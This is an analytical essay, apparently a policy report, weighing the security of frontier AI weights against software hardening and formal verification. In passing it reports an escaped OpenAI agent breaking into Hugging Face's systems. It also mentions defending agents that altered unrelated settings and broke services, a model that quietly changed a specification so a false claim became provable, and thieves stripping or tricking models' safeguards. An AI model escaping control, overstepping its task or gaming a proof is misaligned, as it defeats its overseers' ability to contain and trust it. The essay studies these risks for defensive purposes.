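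This is a strong argument against relying on hardening alone, but less clearly one for guarding weights. Murphy and Stone use it to urge companies to start improving their security now. Supporters of hardening similarly conclude that the work should be done where it reaches organisations that won't do it themselves, as with Operation Patchlight's funding for hospital and utility administrators. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

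### Attacker scarcity

*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, uses the term "attacker scarcity" for what has protected these organisations so far. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert attack, because the few people capable of one have more valuable targets. Larger companies also depend on this scarcity, because they plan for a limited number of serious attempts and hire enough analysts to investigate them.

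A model can overwhelm defenders without carrying out a whole attack. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit used to require rare specialists. If a model can do those parts, an ordinary criminal can handle the rest and move on to the next target sooner. Attempted attacks and false alarms then both increase until security analysts can't keep up.

A theft's effect on scarcity would depend on the thief. A state already employs specialists, so a stolen model would mainly let each of them cover more targets. A gang that sold copies would add new attackers. Open-weight models add them without any theft, and the British evidence suggests that this has begun. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency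 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined hacking software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Better basic security would have stopped many of those attacks, since the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new, but better protection for frontier weights would not have. Still, the victims had plenty of time to deal with these familiar weaknesses and didn't, which counts against hardening as a plan. Attackers with a stolen frontier model would also exploit unfamiliar weaknesses.

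### What this view concedes

Withers recommends that governments do both. The first of his seven recommendations is to strengthen ordinary cybersecurity, which he thinks becomes more important as AI improves, and the sixth is to improve security at AI developers. Irregular thinks that layered defences still work if organisations use AI to keep them in place as systems change, because each layer reduces what an attacker gains from further effort. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand such fixes in a month.

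Withers' doubts are mostly about fixing flaws one at a time. In 2007 the research organisation MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of flaw that any competent developer should have caught, and most of them are still among the most common dangerous flaws. He wants software makers to prevent such mistakes from the start, and the US government to fund AI tools that prove code secure or translate it into languages that rule out memory errors. His claim that the supply of flaws is practically inexhaustible applies to software as companies write it today.

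## The case for removing whole classes of flaw

Because MITRE's "unforgivable" flaws persist, some people conclude that fixing flaws one at a time, however quickly, means defenders must always keep ahead of attackers. They would rather make whole kinds of flaw impossible, and make the companies that ship insecure software pay for the damage. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* states this view most bluntly. Mozilla had just used Mythos Preview and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois thinks this should terrify people, because attackers can search the same way. The company specialises in mathematical proofs about software, so it stands to benefit if people adopt the alternative.

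### Who pays for insecure software

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples was disputed cash machine withdrawals, where American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless and fraud spread. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

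Anderson expected trouble wherever the people who could protect a system were not the ones who would suffer if it failed. The maker of a hospital's X-ray viewer could have replaced the faulty library, but the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm from a break-in. The maker also has good reasons to hurry, because software often becomes more valuable as more people use it. An early product can therefore take the whole market, and a company that delays to improve security may have no customers left to win.

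Buyers can't reward safer products because they can't tell which ones are safer. Anderson illustrated this with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who might get either will offer $2,000. Nobody sells a good car for that, so only bad cars are on offer, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Independent testing should help, but under the schemes Anderson described, the seller chose and paid the tester, and so had a reason to look for a lenient one.

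AI may widen the gap between what manufacturers and buyers know about a product's flaws. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) points out that a manufacturer can now scan its product, record hundreds of confirmed flaws and ship it anyway, while the buyer sees none of them. Making the manufacturer liable would change its incentives, and European law has started to move toward such liability.

### Why searching harder may not be enough

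Anderson also did some arithmetic on finding bugs one at a time. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to hit any particular one. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, a defender with a government behind him, has 10 million hours and finds about 10,000. That is only 1% of the bugs, so Paddy's is almost certainly not among them. (Anderson's paper has Brian finding 100,000 bugs, or 10%, which looks like a slip, since his own assumptions give the lower figures. The correction helps his case.)

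One solution, he suggested, is a single fix that removes many bugs. If half the dangerous ones are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, a better compiler might stop them all. (A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions for the processor.) That would halve the number of bugs Paddy finds, whereas Brian's 10 million hours reduced it by 1%. The model is crude, because real bugs aren't all equally hard to find, but it shows why removing a whole class of bugs can help more than a great deal of searching.

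Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in a recent essay that weak code survived because few people could find serious flaws, and they spent their time where a flaw would fetch a good price. Other software was safe because it wasn't worth their effort. As Sistany summarises the argument, the shortage of expert time had protected weak software, and AI removes that protection. This resembles Irregular's "attacker scarcity", applied to code instead of organisations. Mozilla's experience supports the premise. In a post quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, the company said that finding the bugs that fuzzers miss had been "bottlenecked on scarce human expertise", and that Mythos Preview was now as good at it as the best researchers.

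Chlipala accepts that defenders can scan their own code before they ship it. But they have to scan again whenever the code changes or a better model comes out. A proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind needs redoing when the code changes, but not when attackers get a better model. Even a thief with the most capable model has to attack something the proof doesn't cover.

### How a proof about a program works

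Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The invented image library is a small example. Its flaw was that width times height could exceed the largest 32-bit number (call it M) and roll over.

The specification describes what the program should do. Here it could require that, for every width w and height h between 0 and M, any size the program returns is the true product of w and h.

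The repaired program has two lines:

    if h > 0 and w > (M ÷ h, rounded down), reject the image
    otherwise, return w × h

The proof covers every case in which the program returns a size. If h is 0, the product is 0, which fits in 32 bits. If h is greater than 0, the program has already checked that w is at most M ÷ h, rounded down. Multiplying both sides by h shows that w × h is at most M, so the product fits in this case too. Nothing rolls over in either case, so the program returns the true product.

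A person or an AI model writes this argument in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. It would reject any attempted proof for the original code, because nothing in that code guarantees that w × h is at most M. The image of 65,536 by 65,537 pixels is a counterexample. Testing could easily miss it, because there are 2^64 possible pairs of width and height, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

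The proof checker's kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, so the method suits AI models that are often wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a way of writing security software on this principle, in which an AI agent proposes code and only the checking tools can accept or reject it.

Until recently people had to write the proofs, which took so much work that few did it. The seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart) had 8,700 lines of code. Proving them correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of code (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

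### DARPA's helicopter

In 2012 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which tested whether such work stops real attackers. A team of professional hackers first took control of a small quadcopter running ordinary software. Researchers then rebuilt its critical software using verified components and programming languages that rule out common mistakes. The hackers were given the new source code and six weeks to study it, but could not break in.

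The programme also modified Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and confined ordinary Linux software to a separate compartment. This time the hackers started with full control of that compartment, as if they had already broken in. They could crash the software inside it but couldn't reach the rest of the system.

Only part of the helicopter's software had been verified. The Linux compartment had as many bugs as ever, and the proof mattered because it covered the barriers isolating that compartment from the rest of the system. Six weeks of work by human experts is also a much weaker test than a frontier model could provide today. DARPA had money, specialists and only a few aircraft to rebuild, and a hospital has none of these advantages.

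### Proofs written by AI

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert as its "project manager". In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification mainstream. By autumn 2026, AI models were writing proofs about widely used software on a scale that no human team had attempted.

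The broadest example is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests for open-source libraries. A fuzz test only tries many inputs, but Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It did this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

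The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

These theorems are weaker than seL4's. They show that a library won't crash, but not that it gives the right answer, and Claude couldn't prove some of the targets. They also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips.

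Two security firms, Zellic and V12, have begun formally verifying x86 binaries. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates how much harder this is than verifying RISC-V binaries with a routine that compares two pieces of text. The routine takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that the firms' program used. About six weeks after starting, the firms published a proof covering a complete run of one x86 program. The proof is an early step because it assumes the exact processor in their test machine, among other conditions.

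Google DeepMind proved much more, but about a much smaller piece of software. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the reference code for the messaging app Signal, compiled for ARM. Researchers had long had proofs of security guarantees for Signal's protocol, the rules for exchanging messages. The new proofs connect such guarantees to the code itself. One guarantee is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the work covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

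Proof can also make code safer to change. Fonseca mentions in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic repaired a library for arithmetic on large numbers, then proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

### When the specification is wrong

The specification in the image example is incomplete. A program that rejects every image would satisfy it by never returning a wrong size. The specification should also require the program to accept every image whose size fits. If the library later supports colour images with three bytes per pixel, the memory will be too small even though the theorem is still true.

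Such gaps are easy to spot in two lines of code, but the Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, which people have to trust because no proof covers them. That is three times the length of seL4's code, but far shorter than the 6.5 million lines nobody has to read.

Letting AI write the specification as well is risky. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an AI agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks 89.5% of the time but had the right meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another example, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model silently made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

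Sistany expects that companies facing a deadline will also weaken a specification until the proof succeeds, and wants them to review changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

One reply is to keep people in charge of what the AI proves. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues did this for part of liblzma, a common compression library, in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026). AI agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while humans approved every change to the specifications. Another reply is to prove simple properties, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. That property means the same thing for an X-ray viewer as for a web browser, and trying to prove it would have exposed the colour-image mistake.

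Writing a specification can also expose errors in a design. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic. Formal analysis of a draft uncovered an attack that would have let someone impersonate a user.

A proof doesn't help when the designers are wrong about whom to trust. If they wrongly decide that the viewer should obey any command from inside the hospital's network, a proof can show that it does so perfectly. Sistany thinks such mistakes are often the most valuable to attackers and the most expensive to fix.

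### Unverified neighbours and old code

A verified program still relies on other software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified compression program and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unverified code it needed to run. Proofs about the final machine code, like Anthropic's and DeepMind's, leave fewer such places to attack, but they still assume that the processor and operating system behave as described. Attackers can also use side channels, such as how long a program takes to handle a secret key, so *The Prover Is the Judge* adds timing tests to its proofs. HACMS suggests that verifying the right small part of a system can contain the damage from the rest, but somebody has to design the system around that part.

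The amount of old code is a bigger problem. Chlipala leaves it for later work. Sistany thinks it outweighs everything else, because verification needs code written against a specification, and most of the world's software has no specification. Anthropic's results seven weeks later partly address this objection, because the 123 libraries already existed and the specifications came from tests that people had already written.

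But those were open-source projects with fuzz tests. Much hospital software is closed-source, and its makers may have no comparable tests. Translating old code into a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors, would require less mathematics but has its own difficulties. Makers of closed products could pay for either kind of work, but if Anderson is right, few will while their customers bear the losses.

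## Who gains more when defender and thief hold the same model

Most software won't have such proofs for years, if ever. Until then, its defenders and anyone who steals a frontier model will be searching the same flawed code, possibly with the same model. Parity between defender and thief means only that they have the same weights. They can still differ in computing power, access to source code, knowledge of the target, time and what they are allowed to do.

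*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the research literature that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI would change each one. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the subject has too many sides for a single answer. He calls his assessments preliminary, but they help work out who gains from each difference.

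### What the same weights leave unequal

Computing power affects how much each side gets from the weights. Defenders as a group have far more of it, because the developer and its customers can run many copies at once. But Withers argues that the thief can use all of its computing power on one promising program, while defenders have to protect every program.

Lohn sees a clearer advantage for defence inside the defender's own network. A hospital can easily have a model scan a gigabyte of its software. An intruder would have to run the model on the hospital's machines or copy the gigabyte out of the network, and either might expose the intruder. The defender doesn't have this advantage with open-source libraries, which attackers can download and scan on their own machines.

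Having the source code gives the defender an advantage only where the code is secret. With a closed product such as an X-ray viewer, the manufacturer has the source code, while the thief has only the finished program and must work out what it does from its machine instructions. Models can do this, but it takes extra work, so secrecy favours the manufacturer. The hospital using the viewer doesn't share this advantage, because it doesn't have the source code either and has to hope that the manufacturer searches it for flaws.

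The defender should know the target far better than an intruder does. A hospital can record everything that enters its network and every program that runs on it. It can also change the network by disconnecting a machine or removing software it doesn't need. An intruder has to learn all this by probing, which might set off an alarm. In practice, defenders often waste this advantage. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his people took the time to know a network better than those who designed and guarded it. Equifax, which missed the one application that mattered, shows how that can happen.

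A model could help defenders a lot here, because a hospital can give it more access to the hospital's network than a thief can. Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, every organisation could configure its systems as well as the best-defended large companies do. Small organisations might even become harder targets than large ones, since they have less to attack. But somebody still has to set the model up in each organisation.

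The thief has an advantage because it can try anything on anyone, while a defender may test only its own systems, or those whose owners agree, and has to avoid breaking them. Lohn lists the defender's need for reliability and its bureaucracy among attackers' advantages. But a state that damages another country's power grid may face retaliation, so it may hesitate to let an AI agent choose its own actions.

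A defender who uses the developer's service is also subject to its safeguards, which a thief can avoid. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need agents trained to attack, because only these can show which flaws a real attacker could exploit. They propose confining such agents to audited test networks and using the results to train separate agents that only defend. This would help defenders anticipate attacks, but it would also create another set of weights that thieves would want to steal.

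Having the same model helps the thief in one respect if the hospital uses it to watch its network for intruders. Lohn points out that people can trick AI models, and that a trick is easier to find if the attacker can first test huge numbers of attempts on the same model or a similar one. A thief with a stolen copy can run these tests without the hospital or the developer noticing. Using a different model to guard the network would make the attack harder, as would rules that no model can override, such as holding large file transfers until a person approves them.

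Time can favour either side. Defenders may catch a slow attack partway through, and they may have had the model for months before the theft. But the attacker chooses when to begin, and defenders need time to make repairs.

### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that in ground invasions and in searches for software flaws, extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

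Their model of software flaws is simple. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and without regard to what the other finds. The defender fixes everything it finds, so each flaw the attacker finds has a D/N chance of being useless. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

    A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds 10, the attacker gets 9 zero-days on average, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. The average peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the fortifications France had built by 1940, which left part of its border uncovered. A defence that covers the whole border is much more than twice as good as one that covers half of it.

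An attacker who needs only one flaw does better than this pattern suggests. In the example, each side would have to find about 99 of the 100 flaws before the attacker could expect fewer than one zero-day. Software could stay easy to break into long after the halfway point, where the trend turns in its maker's favour.

Nobody knows where most software is on this curve, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. If the supply is practically inexhaustible, as Withers thinks, defenders never reach the halfway point. Lambert describes the number of vulnerabilities as rising exponentially and expects it to take a long time to level off. This suggests much widely used software is still on the side of the curve that favours attackers, although a small, stable library could cross over long before a web browser does. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and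 Dafoe think the long run decisively favours defence only if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

They also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which is less realistic when both use the same model, because two copies will probably notice many of the same things. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised search tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, and showed that this would help the defender. If both sides found flaws in the same order and made the same effort, the attacker would get no zero-days. Once defenders have searched their code with a model, a stolen copy of it may therefore be less dangerous to that code than a rival's equally good model, which might notice different things. It is hard to tell how much less dangerous, because a thief can give the model different instructions and tools,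 or run it for longer.

### A race for one flaw

In that model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but real fixes take time. A hypothetical race for a single flaw, with invented numbers, shows how much that delay matters.

The defender finds the flaw at a rate of d per month, so finding it takes 1/d months on average. The thief finds it at a rate of a per month. The defender starts h months before the thief and, after finding the flaw, needs p months to get a fix onto every computer. The thief wins if it finds the flaw before every computer is fixed.

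Take the case where h is at least p. If the defender finds the flaw in the first h − p months, the fix is everywhere before the thief even starts. The chance that this doesn't happen is e^(−d(h−p)). From then on, the defender's remaining search and the thief's search are in effect an even start, because the defender's remaining lead exactly covers the time it needs for the fix. The thief wins an even start with a chance of a/(a+d). Its overall chance is therefore:

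    a/(a+d) × e^(−d(h−p))

If p is longer than h, the thief has at least p − h months to search before any fix could be everywhere, even if the defender finds the flaw on its first day. The thief fails to find it in that time with a chance of e^(−a(p−h)), and then loses the even race with a chance of d/(a+d). Its chance of winning is:

    1 − d/(a+d) × e^(−a(p−h))

The table gives the thief's chance when each side takes three months on average to find the flaw.

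| Defender's head start | Fix takes 1 month | Fix takes 6 months | Fix takes 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 93% | 99% |
| 6 months | 9% | 50% | 93% |
| 12 months | 1% | 7% | 50% |

With a six-month head start, a defender who needs one month for the fix leaves the thief a chance of about 9%, compared with about 93% if the fix takes a year. The thief's chance would be even higher with hospital equipment, for which Operation Patchlight cited an average fix time of 491 days.

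Faster searching helps the defender little when fixes are slow. If the defender searches twice as fast, the thief's chance of finding the flaw before it is fixed falls only from 93% to 91%. Even if the defender found the flaw instantly, the thief would still have six months to find it and an 86% chance of doing so. Slowing the thief down helps much more. If the thief had only a tenth as much computing, and therefore took ten times as long, the chance would fall from 93% to 26%.

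These formulas depend on h and p only through their difference, so delaying a theft by six months has the same effect as installing the fix six months sooner. The benefits of guarding weights and hardening software can therefore both be measured in months. But guarding one model's weights doesn't delay an attacker who can download another, so the two aren't interchangeable in practice.

Several assumptions make the race too favorable to the defender. It covers only one flaw, and most systems have many. If a system has ten flaws and the thief has an independent 9% chance of getting each, the thief's chance of getting at least one is about 63%. Another assumption is that the defender's fix works and creates no new flaw.

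The most important assumption is that the thief learns nothing from a published fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that this is unrealistic, since an open-weight model built working exploits from Firefox's public fixes before those fixes had reached users. In the worst case, the thief turns every published fix into an exploit immediately, and so wins unless the fix is on every computer before the thief starts. With the defender's six-month head start, the thief's chance of winning then rises from 9% to 19% when the fix takes a month to reach every computer, and from 93% to 100% when it takes a year.

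Other assumptions favour the thief too much. The thief counts as "winning" even when they find the flaw only a day before the last computer gets the fix, when there may be hardly anyone left to attack. A thief who finds a flaw also still has to write an exploit and get past other defences.

The rates are also the same for every flaw, though some are much harder to find than others. Suppose the head start is six months and a fix takes one. If a flaw is easy and takes each side a month to find, the thief has a 0.3% chance of finding it before it is fixed. If it is hard and takes each side a year, the chance is 33%. So a head start with quick fixes clears out the easy flaws and leaves the thief with the hard ones. Slow fixes remove this benefit. If a fix takes a year, the thief is almost certain to find the easy flaw in time and has a 70% chance of finding the hard one.

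### AI agents on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about the same model in both roles. It reports 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each had to defend its own while breaking into the other's. Each team had one attacking and one defending AI agent, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

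Both agents used the same weights, and neither had a head start. But the defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent got only the address of its target.

| Outcome | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
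| Fixed a flaw, kept all services running and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did much better than attackers when they only had to fix a flaw, and the difference was statistically significant. It disappeared once they also had to keep their services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points when a service went down. Fewer than half of the teams that fixed a flaw kept everything working, and people sometimes had to step in to redirect an agent.

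Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is weak. With only 46 teams, the data are consistent with attackers being anywhere from 22 percentage points more successful than defenders who kept services running to 14 points less successful. The comparison is also slightly odd, since fixing one flaw doesn't make a machine safe, and a team could keep its opponent out just because the opponent was incompetent. The first two authors work for Alias Robotics, which developed the software that ran the agents, and the paper recommends that defenders adopt open-source tools of this kind.

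The time limit probably hurt attackers most. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine, and attackers often ran out of time partway through. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest network. Sonnet 4 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, which may be better both at breaking in and at making repairs without side effects. The effect of the defender's extra obligations probably carries over. A hospital has to make repairs without taking the X-ray viewer offline, a constraint the thief doesn't have.

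### How far open models trail the frontier

The defender's head start depends on how the attacker gets the model. If the attacker waits for a comparable open-weight model, the head start is the time by which open models lag behind closed ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both estimated that lag in July 2026.

AISI compared each open model's release date with that of the closed model it matched in performance. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a person with some technical background could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, which require long sequences of steps, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI put the gap between open and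 closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

The longer estimate comes from fewer tests, and AISI gives it less weight, but it may be more relevant to a thief who wants to take over a whole network. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result with different tests. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the gap was about four months. But Mythos Preview, released in April, was already well ahead. In a test of building exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible milestones, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

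Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the frontier, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In the same Chrome test, the best American models built exploits that let an attacker run arbitrary code for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the network in one of ten attempts. The institutes didn't estimate how many months behind these results put Kimi K3.

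Just after the frontier jumps, open models can therefore be only a few months behind but much less capable. AISI warned that its figure couldn't predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, soon came close to matching it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3 than AISI gave for GLM-5.2, but the two used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

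The attacker's chance depends heavily on the defender's head start and on how long a fix takes. With the same search rates and a six-month fix, the chance is 74% if the head start is four months, 36% if it is seven and 13% if it is ten. With a one-month fix, the chance is 18% even if the head start is four months.

These figures are all for an attacker who waits for an open model. If a thief steals the weights on the day defenders get access, defenders have no head start, and the thief's chance is 64% even if the fix takes a month. If the theft happens two months earlier, while the developer is still testing the model internally, the chance is 82%. Securing the weights better during those months would protect the defenders' head start when they have the most to lose.

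### Which defenders have the model

The race also depends on a defender using the model to examine the code. If no defender does, d is zero, and the thief eventually finds the flaw no matter how long the head start was. The defender's head start therefore differs for every piece of software.

Project Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations protect a very large number of people, since an update to a major browser protects everyone who installs it. But the project wouldn't include a small company that makes X-ray viewers, or most hospitals. OpenAI's programme is open to more kinds of applicant. In November it added the model described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which OpenAI trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that the researcher sets. Those limits help a defender who has permission to test one system but not the one next to it, though a thief would want to remove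 them.

Organisations outside these programmes can pay for the public version of a frontier model, with its safeguards on. A thief could run a stolen copy without those safeguards and so get more capability from the same weights.

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when the escaped OpenAI agent got into its systems. The company said that AI models' safeguards had blocked requests from the people investigating and containing the break-in. Such refusals are hard to avoid entirely because an attacker might ask the same questions that a defender may need answered, such as what a piece of malicious code does or what an intruder could reach next.

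Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that fending off the attack took real effort. So a company under attack by an agent from a frontier developer relied on a model months behind the frontier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help build an exploit in ten longer tasks. Responders could also run it on their own machines, without sending evidence of a break-in to an outside company.

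Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes from this that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who finds this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

The case supports Delangue on the narrower point that defenders need a model that will answer them during an emergency. Hugging Face had the engineers to set one up while under attack. Few hospitals have such engineers, so an open model probably helps their attackers more than it helps them. Vetted access to a closed model would meet the same need with less risk, provided the developer approves responders before an attack.

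Government reviews could shorten the head start further if they delay that access. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web says it reportedly doesn't cover open-source models so far. If a review held back a closed model for two months, defenders would lose two months of searching, while developers of open models could keep releasing theirs.

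## Whether defenders can find the dangerous flaws first

A longer head start helps only if defenders use it to find flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. That requires defenders to find some of the same flaws a thief would, and the supply of flaws to shrink as people search. If a program has so many flaws that every searcher finds different ones, defenders can fix hundreds and the thief will still have almost as many to exploit.

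### Rescorla's question

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws was worth the effort. A flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it, and publishing a fix reveals it to attackers. So a fix reduces harm only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway.

In an example with invented figures, attackers find 10 flaws at random in each of two programs, one with 20 flaws and one with 10,000. A flaw they find in secret exposes every installation, but one they learn about from a published fix exposes only the installations that update late, say 10%.

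| For any one flaw | Program with 20 flaws | Program with 10,000 flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that attackers find it themselves | 50% | 0.1% |
| Average share of installations exposed if defenders leave it alone | 50% | 0.1% |
| Share exposed if defenders find it and publish a fix | 10% | 10% |

In the small program, the fix cuts exposure to a fifth. In the large one, it makes things a hundred times worse.

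If a stolen frontier model lets attackers find 5,000 of the 10,000 flaws, they again have a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, and fixing it is again much better than leaving it. So Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone gets weaker as attackers get better at searching. But he also doubted that fixing flaws makes a program noticeably safer, and that doubt remains. In the large program, defenders would have to fix thousands of flaws to greatly reduce the number attackers could find.

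Older evidence is mixed on whether software runs out of flaws as people find them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI has done in vulnerability research, cites one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software and another that found a decline in flaws in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

### How often two people find the same flaw

When Rescorla defended his paper on a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the bugs he found were very often ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied rediscovery enough to settle the question. Two groups published measurements of it in 2017.

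Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. The average flaw survived almost seven years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15% to 20% of these were found independently by at least two people within a year.

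The studies' rates differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret, so they had good reason to choose obscure ones. The other study's flaws came from projects that many researchers were searching at once, often for rewards, and some were easy to find. Both methods also miss cases where a spy agency finds a flaw and tells nobody, so the true rates are probably higher.

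If a hypothetical 10% of users update late, fixing a flaw does more good than harm within a year under the higher estimate, but not under RAND's. Over longer periods, the case for fixing improves even at RAND's rate. If 5.7% of the remaining secret flaws come to light each year, about a quarter do so within five years.

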